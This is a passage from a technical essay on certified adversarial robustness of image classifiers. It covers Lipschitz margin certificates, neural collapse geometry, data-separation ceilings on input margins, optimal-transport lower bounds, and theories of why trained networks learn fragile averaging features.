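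*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea for a network that predicts which of two pictures looks more like a third. The divisor is the distance between the two candidates' feature vectors. If two fairly similar candidates are 0.5 apart, for example, the certified radius is four times what dividing by 2 would give.

At full collapse the logit margin is 2 sin²(θ/2), so the corollary gives a radius of sin²(θ/2)/L, which is sin(θ/2) times the repaired theorem's radius. The two radii are equal for two opposite classes, but the corollary's is about 25% smaller for ten classes in a simplex arrangement and about 29% smaller for a hundred.

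### How much separation can contribute

The largest possible θ is known. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget a class, includes a proof that the simplex arrangement maximises the smallest angle between C unit vectors, and that no other arrangement does, apart from rotations. The feature space needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Since cos θ is then −1/(C−1) and sin²(θ/2) = (1 − cos θ)/2, it follows that

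sin(θ/2) = √( C / (2(C − 1)) )

The same number appeared eight years before the theorem, in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018). Pang, Du and Zhu modelled each class as a round Gaussian cloud whose centre must lie within a fixed distance of the origin. They proved that half the smallest distance between centres is at most that fixed distance times the square root above, and that only the simplex arrangement reaches this bound.

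Pang and colleagues used this half-distance to approximate the classifier's robustness, because the average distance from a sample to the boundary approaches this value as the clouds move apart. The clouds lie in their network's feature space, so the half-distance is a feature margin, not an input margin.

The table gives the values at full collapse and the largest L that would certify the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation of 8/255. The last column converts that L to an ordinary ℓ2 constant for images with 3,072 values.

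| Classes | Angle θ | sin(θ/2) | Corollary: sin²(θ/2) | L must be below | ℓ2 constant below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1 | 1 | 31.9 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 96.4° | 0.745 | 0.556 | 23.8 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 90.6° | 0.711 | 0.505 | 22.7 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 90° | 0.707 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 0.41 |

Going from ten classes to any larger number lowers sin(θ/2) by at most 5%. The number of dimensions also has little effect. A thousand classes do not fit into a simplex arrangement in 512 dimensions, but they can all be at least 90 degrees apart, for example if they lie along the positive and negative directions of the coordinate axes. At 90 degrees, sin(θ/2) is 0.7071, compared with 0.7075 for the simplex arrangement.

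Training also can't improve the bound much by spreading the weight vectors apart, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. Ten random unit vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a smallest angle of around 84 degrees, which gives sin(θ/2) ≈ 0.67, about nine tenths of the maximum for ten vectors. If the weight vectors start this far apart, moving them to the best possible arrangement improves the bound by only about a tenth. L has no comparable limit and can differ between networks by orders of magnitude.

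The misalignment angle α matters much more than the last few degrees of θ. For ten classes, θ/2 is 48.2 degrees, and a misalignment of 3.2 degrees lowers the bound as much as increasing the number of classes from ten to infinity. A misalignment of 20 degrees lowers the bound from 0.745/L to 0.472/L, and a misalignment of 40 degrees lowers it to 0.142/L.

*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of α on training images by reporting the mean squared distance between each image's feature vector and the weight vector of its class. This distance was 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 with NTCE, a loss the paper introduces to produce collapse in networks with unit-length features and weights. The squared distance between unit vectors at angle α is 2 − 2 cos α, so these values correspond to about 16 and 6 degrees. If the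 weight vectors form a simplex arrangement, the repaired bounds at those angles are 0.53/L and 0.64/L.

Ordinary cross-entropy training gave a mean squared distance of 0.59 on CIFAR-10. If that figure also comes from vectors scaled to length 1, the angle is about 45 degrees, which leaves only 3 of the 48 degrees and lowers the bound to about 0.05/L. All these angles come from averages, so some training images must lie further from their weight vectors, and the features of unseen images may be even less well aligned.

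A large α does not always mean a small margin, because the bound assumes that the features lean directly towards a rival. Neural collapse itself can produce a harmless lean. In the definition from Kothapalli's (2022) review *Neural Collapse*, the weight vectors line up with the class centres after their common average is subtracted, but the network's features still include that average.

If a final ReLU makes all features non-negative, no two feature vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. If ten classes then collapse to ten perpendicular unit vectors, the weight vectors form a simplex arrangement, but each feature vector is 18.4 degrees from its own weight vector. The repaired theorem gives a feature margin of at least 0.496, while the true value is 0.707. The bound is loose because the angle comes from the feature vectors' common average, which adds the same amount to every score and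 so brings no rival class closer to winning. For a single image, computing the feature margin directly is therefore better.

### The sensitivity that 8/255 requires

With ten classes and perfect alignment, certifying 8/255 requires L to be below 0.745 divided by 0.0314, or about 23.8. This limit is stricter than it looks because L compares two different norms. If the feature map has an ℓ2 constant K, the earlier conversion between norms guarantees only that L is at most √3072 K, or about 55.4K. Certifying 8/255 by this route therefore requires K to be below about 0.43, which means the feature map must shrink the distance between any two images by more than half.

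Certifiable networks usually aim for a feature map with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant K of 1, which is too large to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. With unit-length features, full collapse and ten classes, K = 1 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.745. This exceeds the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 but converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only about 3.4/255. With α at 16 degrees, certifying 8/255 requires K below about 0.30.

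The conversion can be pessimistic. For a feature map that reads a single pixel value, L and K are equal, because an ℓ∞ perturbation can change that value by at most ε, however many other values change. For most useful feature maps, the ratio L/K is between 1 and 55.4. A good direct bound on L, if one is available, can therefore give a larger radius than converting from ℓ2.

### The cost of unit-length features

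The original proof sets the lengths of features and weights to 1 "without loss of generality". Normalising the features doesn't change the predictions if there are no constants b_k, because dividing a feature vector by its length divides all its scores by the same positive number. Normalising weight vectors of different lengths can change which class has the highest score, so the weights need to have length 1 from the start. Normalising the features can also increase the Lipschitz constant, because dividing by a small length magnifies differences. For example, two feature vectors of length 0.01 that point in opposite directions are 0.02 apart before normalisation and 2 apart after it.

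An inequality from 1964 gives the general cost. For any two non-zero vectors u and v in Euclidean space,

‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖ ≤ 2‖u − v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

Dunkl and Williams proved the inequality for every norm with a 4 in place of the 2, and in the same year Kirk and Smiley showed that the 2 is enough only for norms that come from a dot product, as Euclidean length does (Alonso and Martín, 2026, *Some results on the Dunkl–Williams constant*). To prove the Euclidean case, let a and b be the lengths of u and v, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. If we square both sides and multiply by (a + b)², the right side exceeds the left by 2(1 + c)(a − b)², which is never negative.

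If every feature vector has length at least m before normalisation, the right side is at most ‖u − v‖/m. Normalisation can therefore turn a constant K into one as large as K/m. This bound can't be improved in general, because the inequality is an equality when both vectors have length m. If the features can shrink to zero, the normalised map is undefined where they are zero, and it may have no finite constant.

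Normalisation also does nothing to improve the certificate. The proof of the repaired theorem works for a feature vector of any length ‖φ(x)‖ if the distance to the boundary is multiplied by that length. If K now compares ℓ∞ changes to the input with changes to the unnormalised features, the two certificates for the same classifier are

- without normalisation: ‖φ(x)‖ sin(θ/2 − α) / K
- with normalisation: m sin(θ/2 − α) / K

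The first certificate is never smaller than the second, because m is the shortest feature length any input can produce. If feature lengths range from 0.2 to 5, the first certificate is 25 times the second for an image with feature length 5. A local constant recovers part of the difference, since a small perturbation cannot shorten a long feature vector much.

Ghazanfari and colleagues avoid the factor 1/m by projecting the features onto the unit ball. The projection shortens any vector longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves shorter vectors unchanged, which never increases the distance between two vectors. The output has length 1 only if the original length was at least 1, so the network first adds a fixed vector to all the features to lengthen them, and it abstains if the result is still shorter than 1. It never abstained on the dataset of human similarity judgements they tested it on. A perturbation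 could still cause an abstention if an image's features are only just long enough. If the map before the projection has an ℓ2 constant of 1, a length of at least 1 + ε at the original image rules this out for ℓ2 perturbations up to ε.

Adding a fixed vector creates another problem, because it turns all the features towards one direction. If two feature vectors lie at 1 and −1 on the first axis, adding 10 to both along the second axis increases their lengths from 1 to about 10.05 but shrinks the angle between them from 180 degrees to about 11. After the projection they are 0.2 apart instead of 2, so a certificate that still uses a constant of 1 loses nine tenths of its radius.

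## The ceiling set by the data: separation before the network

The certificates so far are lower bounds on the input margin. The data alone also set an upper bound, which holds for every network. If two inputs get different labels, their input margins add up to at most the distance between them. Two such images that lie 0.2 apart can't both have a margin above 0.1, however far apart their feature vectors are.

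### No feature map can create margin

If two inputs x and x′ have different predicted labels, their input margins m and m′ sum to at most ‖x − x′‖. Every point less than m away from x has the same predicted label as x, and the same holds for x′ and m′. If m + m′ were larger than ‖x − x′‖, some point on the line segment between the inputs would lie in both regions and have two different labels, which is impossible. The argument works in any norm and assumes nothing about the classifier, not even continuity.

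The certificate for class centres, (Δ − 2ρ)/(2L), obeys the same limit. Suppose φ(x) and φ(x′) each lie within ρ of their own class centre, and the two centres are at least Δ apart. Then the feature vectors are at least Δ − 2ρ apart. They are also at most L‖x − x′‖ apart, by the definition of L. Therefore

(Δ − 2ρ) / (2L) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ / 2

Training can make Δ arbitrarily large, but L must also grow, because L is at least (Δ − 2ρ)/‖x − x′‖ for every such pair.

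A feature map can preserve or waste the separation of the data, but it cannot increase it. In the one-dimensional ramp example, the two inputs are 2 apart. The gentle ramp gives each a margin of 1, while the steep ramp at c = 0.98 gives margins of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same total. In more dimensions, a network can leave both inputs with margins close to zero.

### How far apart the images are

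*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines classes as *r-separated* if any two examples from different classes lie at least 2r apart. It proves that for r-separated classes there is always a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r.

The proof uses the nearest-example construction from the section on the basic theorem, but replaces each class's training examples with every input the class can contain. It works in any norm, and the guaranteed radius is again half the separation, which is r here. Dividing the distances by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. If the closest two inputs from different classes are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can give both a margin larger than r.

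The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no way to build it, because nobody has a list of every input a class can contain.

Yang and colleagues then measured ℓ∞ distances in four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). The table gives the smallest distance between two images with different labels, on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The last column is half the smaller of the two distances, which is the ceiling for the closest pair.

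| Data set | Usual attack size | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, test and training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The ceiling is above the usual attack size in all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it is 3.4 times as large. The closest pair of training images from different classes there differs by 54 of 255 steps in at least one colour value. The ratio is smallest on SVHN, at 1.5.

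These figures exclude a handful of bad images. One SVHN picture appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and three pictures in Restricted ImageNet are labelled both as a cat and as a dog. The distance within such a pair is zero, so every classifier gets at least one copy wrong. Yang and colleagues also removed a few noisy or mislabelled images.

The CIFAR-10 distance also sets a lower bound on the feature map's Lipschitz constant L. At full collapse, the centres of ten classes with unit-length features in a simplex arrangement are 1.49 apart. Two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart and must map to different centres, so L is at least 1.49/0.212, or about 7. Certifying 8/255 requires L below 23.8. The training data therefore allow a certifiable feature map, but its L must lie between about 7 and 23.8, a range of a factor of 3.4.

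Yang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network can represent such a classifier by training networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled every test image correctly, and 99.99% of them under attack at radius 0.031. This suggests that the architecture is not the obstacle, though it doesn't measure performance on new images. When trained without the test images, networks using the same method reached 83.87% accuracy on unperturbed test images and 41.75% under attack. The best model on the public leaderboard has since reached 75.28% under attack, still far below what the distances between classes allow.

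### Separated classes can still be hard to learn

Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from a training set. In one control experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the separation again. The closest training images with different labels were still 0.125 apart, which puts the ceiling at twice the standard attack size. By the construction above, some classifier fits these random labels perfectly and robustly, yet no classifier could predict the random label of a new image. Much of the measured separation must come from the fact that any two photographs differ somewhere, whatever they show.

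*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves that robust learning can be hopeless even when accurate learning is trivial. The proof uses inputs with d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an unknown rule assigns a label, also +1 or −1, to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

Accurate classification is easy here because the sign of the last coordinate is the label. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and applies the rule, so no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its output. Inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of those coordinates, so the classes are r-separated with r = 1.

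But an attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ. The learner then has to know the rule, which the training examples show only for the combinations they contain. With 23 coordinates, there are about 4.2 million combinations of the first 22, and 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most 50.6%. Each extra coordinate doubles the number of examples needed to cover the same share of combinations.

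Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the data needed. Suppose all inputs lie in the unit cube and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size δ. Then about 37 · (1/δ)^d random training examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to reach 99% robust accuracy against perturbations of size δ/2. With that many examples, nearly every new input has a training example within δ, while examples from other classes are at least 2δ away. For δ = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this number is about 37 followed by 3,072 zeros.

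Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, so this number is a poor guide to how many photographs a practical method needs. The experiments are more informative. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust performance rose reliably with the amount of training data. Prach and Lampert also found directions in the images that, like the tiny last coordinate, carry very little of the variation but still allow accurate, non-robust classification.

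Learning a robust classifier can take less data when the classes are farther apart than the attack requires. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies classes that a hyperplane can separate with a distance of at least r, the attack radius, on each side. If that distance need not exceed r, any learning method trained on n examples in d dimensions has an expected robust error of at least order d/n on some such data. The support vector machine's error on unperturbed examples from the same data is only of order 1/n.

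Many hyperplanes separate the classes, but there may be only one that lies at least r from both. Finding it requires examples near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows with the dimension.

If the data leave an extra distance γ beyond r, many hyperplanes are robust and the error bound no longer depends on the dimension. A simple method perturbs each training example as harmfully as possible and corrects the hyperplane if it then fails. Its robust error is at most of order (D/γ)²/n, where D is the diameter of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend this upper bound to classifiers that are linear in a fixed feature space, but not to networks that learn their features.

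### When the classes overlap

If the classes overlap, the smallest distance between them is zero and is no help. A classifier may still be robust on most inputs, so the useful quantity is the lowest robust error any classifier can reach. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, computed this error for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty.

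Two examples from different classes conflict at attack size ε if an attacker can turn both into the same input. For norm-bounded perturbations, this happens when they are at most 2ε apart. No classifier can withstand the attack on both. Let C be the smallest possible share of non-conflicting pairs when every example of one class is paired with an example of the other. Every conflicting pair forces at least one error, so the robust error is at least (1 − C)/2.

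For example, suppose there are ten images per class and at most four conflicting pairs can be chosen with no image in common. Then C is 0.6, and any classifier must make an error within ε of at least 4 of the 20 images. This bound is exact because a classical theorem on matchings guarantees that removing some set of four images ends all conflicts. A classifier can then assign the correct label to everything within ε of the other sixteen.

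Two Gaussian clouds make a good worked case. Let the classes have centres at μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and let the attacker use ℓ2 perturbations of size ε. The lowest possible robust error is

Q(‖μ‖ − ε)

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and ε is at most ‖μ‖. To see that no classifier can do better, let the attacker shift every example by ε towards the other class. The centres are now ‖μ‖ − ε from the midpoint, and Q(‖μ‖ − ε) is the lowest error with which anyone can tell the shifted clouds apart. The hyperplane halfway between the centres attains this value. An example fails there only if it lies on the wrong side or within ε of the boundary, which has exactly that probability.

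If the centres are 4 apart, ‖μ‖ is 2. The lowest possible error is 2.3% without an attack, 6.7% at ε = 0.5 and 15.9% at ε = 1. At ε = 2 it is 50%, no better than guessing.

The answer does not depend on the dimension, but distances between samples do. In 3,072 dimensions, two draws from different clouds are typically about 78 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 draws from each would almost certainly be more than 70 apart. Anyone who measured separation on such a sample would conclude that a radius of 35 was achievable, although no classifier beats guessing at ε = 2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not whole distributions. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets, but the sample in the Gaussian example has no close pairs either.

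Even when class centres are far apart, an ℓ∞ attacker may be able to undo much of their separation. The attacker can shift every coordinate by ε at once, which removes the class difference in any coordinate where the centre is within ε of zero. Suppose μ has one coordinate of 1 and 400 coordinates of 0.1. Using all of them gives an error of 1.3% without an attack. At ε = 0.1, the 400 small coordinates no longer help distinguish the classes, and the lowest robust error is Q(0.9), or 18.4%. The classifier that achieves this ignores the small coordinates, which raises its error on unperturbed inputs from 1.3% to 15.9%, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for these data.

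Bhagoji and colleagues applied the pairing method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, such as the cats and horses of CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were too well separated for the bounds to be informative. For ℓ2 attacks, robustly trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap widened as ε grew. On CIFAR-10, training stopped converging beyond ε = 1.5, well before the bound reached the level of guessing. According to Yang and colleagues, bounds of this kind are zero on standard data sets at the usual attack sizes, so they can't explain the errors of current robust models. As in the Gaussian example, a bound computed from a sample can also miss overlap in the full distribution.

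With more than two classes, conflicts between pairs of examples don't fully determine the best achievable accuracy. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, therefore also record which larger groups of examples an attacker can turn into the same input. Take three equally likely examples from three classes, all at ℓ2 distance s from one another. Once ε reaches s/2, every pair conflicts, and a classifier that picks at random between the two possible classes at each meeting point is right half the time. At ε = 0.577s, the attacker can move all three examples to a common point, and the best success rate drops to a third.

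Let q_v be the probability that the classifier is right about example v under the worst attack. The best classifier maximises the average of these probabilities, subject to the constraint that the q_v add up to at most 1 for any group of examples from different classes that the attacker can move to the same point. This is a linear program, but the number of groups can be very large. Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints, so the result is still a lower bound on the error. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fell much further short of the optimum with several classes than with two.

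These results count errors, whereas most networks train on cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends them to cross-entropy and several other losses. For cross-entropy, the constraints stay the same and the objective becomes the average of −log q_v. In the three-example case, the lowest loss is 0.69 when only pairs conflict and 1.10 when all three do. The error rates of 1/2 and 2/3 are also lower bounds on the cross-entropy, but weaker ones. In experiments with only 50 images of each of four MNIST digits, ignoring groups of more than two classes made little difference at small attack sizes.

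### Limits for a fixed feature map

The bounds above apply to any classifier. Fixing a feature map can worsen this limit but cannot improve it. In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) ask what is the lowest robust loss any classifier can achieve using only the features.

The answer depends on collisions. Let u and v be inputs from different classes. They collide at size ε if there are perturbations δ and δ′, each no larger than ε, with φ(u + δ) = φ(v + δ′). Whatever comes after the feature map must give both perturbed inputs the same label, so it fails on at least one of them. Let ε* be the smallest size at which u and v collide. It lies between two familiar quantities:

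‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖ / (2L) ≤ ε* ≤ ‖u − v‖ / 2

The upper limit holds because an attacker can always move both inputs to their midpoint, where their features are equal. The lower limit holds because each perturbation moves its feature vector by at most Lε, so two vectors can meet only if they start at most 2Lε apart.

For a pair of ReLU units, the upper limit, the lower limit and the true value can all differ. Let u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). They are 12.04 apart, so the upper limit is 6.02. Their features are (1, 4) and (9, 0), which are 8.94 apart, and L is 1, so the lower limit is 4.47. The true value is 5. Moving u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5) shifts each point by 5 and gives both the features (4, 0). The true value is about 1 below the upper limit because the ReLU maps both 0 and −5 to 0.

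ε* cannot be found from the features of the unperturbed inputs alone. Suppose the feature map takes a point in the plane and returns only its direction from the origin. Two points in the same direction, at distances 10 and 0.1 from the origin, have identical features. A perturbation of size 0.1 changes the first point's direction by at most 0.6 degrees, but one slightly larger than 0.1 can give the second point any direction. Normalising short feature vectors is risky because small changes to them can likewise cause large changes in direction.

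For a linear map and ℓ2 perturbations, ε* is half the length of the part of u − v that the map does not discard. It does not depend on how much the map shrinks that part, so a layer can shrink a direction a thousandfold without causing collisions, although the classes may then lie very close together in feature space. More generally, ε* = ‖u − v‖/2 for any feature map that never sends two inputs to the same point. A large ε* therefore shows only that some classifier on top of the features could be robust. That classifier may have to be extremely sensitive to small changes in the features, and a trained linear last layer may be much less robust.

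For ReLU networks, finding the smallest collision is hard. The method starts from the midpoint, where a collision is certain, and looks for smaller ones among inputs that switch the same units on and off. It then moves to neighbouring on-off patterns as long as this yields smaller collisions. It may miss the smallest collision, but every collision it finds is real, so the lower bound on the loss is valid.

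Bhagoji and colleagues ran this search on small networks for two-class problems from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In fully connected networks, the first linear layer raised the lowest achievable loss. It maps 784 pixel values to 300 numbers, so it discards at least 484 directions. The first ReLU layer raised the loss considerably more, and the second linear layer added little. Features from adversarially trained networks allowed a lower robust loss than features from ordinary training, though the gains diminished as the training perturbations grew. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide did worse. A first convolutional layer did no measurable harm, since its output has more dimensions than the image.

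## Constructed cases: separated classes, thin margins

The distances between CIFAR-10 images allow much larger input margins than trained networks have. A feature map can make the margin much smaller than these distances allow, as the steep ramp in the one-dimensional example does, but that ramp was an arbitrary choice. Several theorists have looked for settings in which fitting the data, or training on it with gradient descent, leads to such small margins. In these settings, the classes lie far apart and the network's scores separate them cleanly, yet a small perturbation changes the label.

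### One point per class

*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Network Classifiers* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) draws d random points in d dimensions, with independent standard normal coordinates, and makes each point its own class. Any two points are then about √(2d) apart. For d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is about 78, so a nearest-point classifier withstands perturbations of up to roughly 39.

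The network in the theorem has perfect one-hot outputs, so at each of the d points the correct class scores 1 and every other class scores 0. By the theorem, a perturbation of constant size changes the label, however large d is.

The proof treats the network as linear, so the score of class j is a dot product p_j · x with a fixed vector p_j. This score must be zero at the other d − 1 points, so p_j is perpendicular to all of them. Those points span d − 1 dimensions, so p_j has only one possible direction. The score at x_j therefore depends only on the component of x_j along that direction. This component is a single standard normal number, usually smaller than 1, although x_j has a length of about 55. Subtracting this component from x_j lowers the winning score from 1 to 0.

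Gao and colleagues do this with a triangular matrix. They rotate the coordinates so that the first point can be nonzero only in the first coordinate, the second point only in the first two, and so on. The last entry on the diagonal is then the single normal number above. Changing the last two coordinates of the last point lowers its own class's score from 1 to 0 and raises the previous class's score from 0 to 1. This change has a typical length of about 2, and half of it makes the two scores equal, so the input margin is around 1, compared with 39 for the nearest-point rule.

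The paper calls this *feature compression*. The difference between two classes is spread over all d dimensions, but the decision depends on a tiny part of it. The one-hot outputs of two classes are √2 apart for every d, but the sensitivity varies with d. For d = 3,072, the Lipschitz constant of this linear map is typically about 100, and the certificate for the whole score function is only about 0.007.

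The theorem's statement allows a nonlinear hidden layer, but its proof multiplies the weight matrices as if that layer were linear, so it establishes a much narrower result. A ReLU network can be a counterexample. Each class gets one ReLU unit, which projects the input onto the direction of x_j and subtracts 28. At x_j the result is about 27. At any other data point the projection is a standard normal variable, which hardly ever exceeds 5, so the unit outputs exactly 0. Dividing each unit's output by its value at x_j gives perfect one-hot outputs, and this network withstands every perturbation of length up to 20.

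Even for linear networks, most of the reduction in margin comes from requiring the other scores to be exactly zero. The scores x_j · x / d are close to 1 at the correct point and typically within 0.02 of zero at the others, and they give a margin of about 39. Removing the remaining errors of 0.02 reduces the margin by a factor of about 40. The margin also depends on the number of points. With 1,536 points in 3,072 dimensions, each p_j can be chosen from a 1,537-dimensional subspace, and the linear one-hot network has a margin of about 28.

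A second theorem covers data that fill the space more densely. Gao and colleagues multiply each of the 2^d possible vectors of d signs by a random matrix and use the last sign as the label. The two classes are at least a constant times √d apart. If a linear network outputs exactly +1 or −1 at every point, its output cannot vary along the first d − 1 columns of the matrix. Its decision therefore again depends on a single direction, and a perturbation of constant size flips the decision.

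Trained linear networks came close to this prediction in 12 dimensions. Of 50 networks, 20 classified every training point correctly, and 18 of those had learned nearly the predicted direction. On average they could withstand a perturbation 36% as long as the matrix's last column, compared with the predicted 33%. The nearest-point rule withstands perturbations about as long as the column itself. For ReLU networks in 17 dimensions, attacks succeeded with perturbations about 15% as long as the column.

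### Compression in image classifiers

For deep networks, Gao and colleagues replace the matrix argument with one about paths. Let g be the correct class's lead over a rival. Along a straight line from an image to an image of the rival class, g changes at each step in proportion to the length of its gradient times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line. If an attacker follows the gradient instead, the cosine no longer reduces the change in g. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the attacker's path is therefore shorter than the straight line by a factor equal to the average cosine.

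They measured this on four pairs of ImageNet photographs, each showing an English springer and an Afghan hound. In three pairs the average cosine was between 0.002 and 0.004, only slightly higher than for two random directions in a space of that dimension. The attacks had to be about 5.8 long, which is 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs.

These numbers do not fit the simple version of the argument, because in those three pairs the cosines alone predict attacks about ten times smaller than the ones found. The gradient's length must therefore vary a lot along the line, so Gao and colleagues weight each cosine by it, which brings the predictions to between 3% and 8%. But the weighted sum is the total change in g between the two photographs. Dividing it by the gradient's length at the first photograph, as they do, gives the usual linear estimate of how far an attack must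 go. Agreement with this estimate suggests that g is nearly linear around the photograph, and we would expect such agreement whatever caused the fragility.

On MNIST the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues blanked out part of the upper stroke in five handwritten sevens until the network classified them as ones. Attacks on the original sevens needed perturbations between 25% and 82% as large as half the distance to the altered copies. The evidence that compression is "the root cause" of fragility in image classifiers is thin, since it comes from only nine images in all. A short version from March 2026 has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

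### Clusters and their averages

The one-hot theorem assumes what the network outputs, whereas a second group of results derives a fragile network from training. Many settings of the weights fit a training set equally well, and gradient descent's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is its *implicit bias*. Theorists often study this bias through gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For two-layer ReLU networks that already classify the training data correctly, gradient flow on the usual losses heads towards a stationary point of an optimization problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a lead of at least 1, and small weights do not guarantee large input margins.

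*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that when data points are nearly orthogonal, some network withstands perturbations of order √d, but gradient flow converges to one whose predictions flip under much smaller perturbations. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to clusters of points, where the trained network is accurate on new data but still vulnerable to small perturbations.

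*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) describes what such a network computes. The data form K clusters whose centres are perpendicular unit vectors. Some clusters are positive and the rest negative, and the training labels give the class but not the cluster. Any two centres are √2 apart, so no classifier can have a margin above 0.71 at every centre.

In one construction, the data form 100 clusters, 50 in each class. One accurate classifier sums the input's components along the 50 positive centres and, separately, along the 50 negative centres, applies a ReLU to each sum, and compares the results. At a positive centre, the sums are 1 and 0. An attacker can make both sums 0.5 by subtracting 0.01 from each positive component and adding 0.01 to each negative one, which puts the input on the decision boundary. This perturbation has length only 0.1, or 1/√K for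 K clusters, because it is spread over 100 perpendicular directions.

A more robust classifier sets negative components to zero and cubes the rest before adding them. The same perturbation then leaves a positive sum of 0.97 and a negative sum of 0.00005. Min and Vidal prove that this classifier withstands perturbations of size arbitrarily close to 0.71 when the clusters are tight enough and the dimension is high enough.

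The first classifier is fragile because its lead can change quickly as the input moves. The lead at a cluster centre is 1 for any K, but its Lipschitz constant is √K. Dividing the lead by this constant gives the certificate 1/√K, which is exact at the centres.

### Why training finds the average

A rough reason for training to favour the averaging classifier is that it fits the data with much smaller weights. Let the size of a hidden unit be the length of its input weights times its output weight, which is half the sum of their squares when the two are equal. Suppose a class has 50 clusters and the network must output 1 at each centre. A single unit pointing in the average direction has a cosine of 1/√50 with every centre, so it needs a size of √50, or about 7.1. Fifty units, each pointing at one centre, need a total size of 50.

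Min and Vidal change this balance with an activation function that raises the ReLU output to a power p and divides it by the length of the unit's weight vector to the power p − 1. A unit then responds weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. The shared unit now needs a size of 50^(p/2), which is about 354 for p = 3, while the separate units still need 50. By this count, the separate units need a smaller size than the shared unit once p exceeds 2.

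The 2024 paper conjectured that training from small initial weights leads to the averaging classifier with ordinary ReLU and to the robust one when p is at least 3. Its simulations with ten clusters agreed. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) then proved the ReLU part of the conjecture for a network in which only the first layer is trained. Soon after training starts, the weights of every hidden unit are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, whereas the results of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues describe the limit as training time goes to infinity.

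Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that, with p above 2, gradient flow on clean data alone converges to a classifier whose margin is close to the best possible. The proof assumes squared loss, equally large and tight clusters, and small initial weights. In a simulation with 20 clusters, two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a tanh network and a linear classifier were all fragile after training, while the network with p = 3 had nearly optimal robustness.

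The modified activation also helped on data that do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Min and Vidal trained small networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, so that each digit acts as a cluster. Larger values of p gave higher accuracy under attack, but the hidden units did not learn individual digits. The hidden features also varied in more directions than in the ReLU network, so the more robust network's features had collapsed less.

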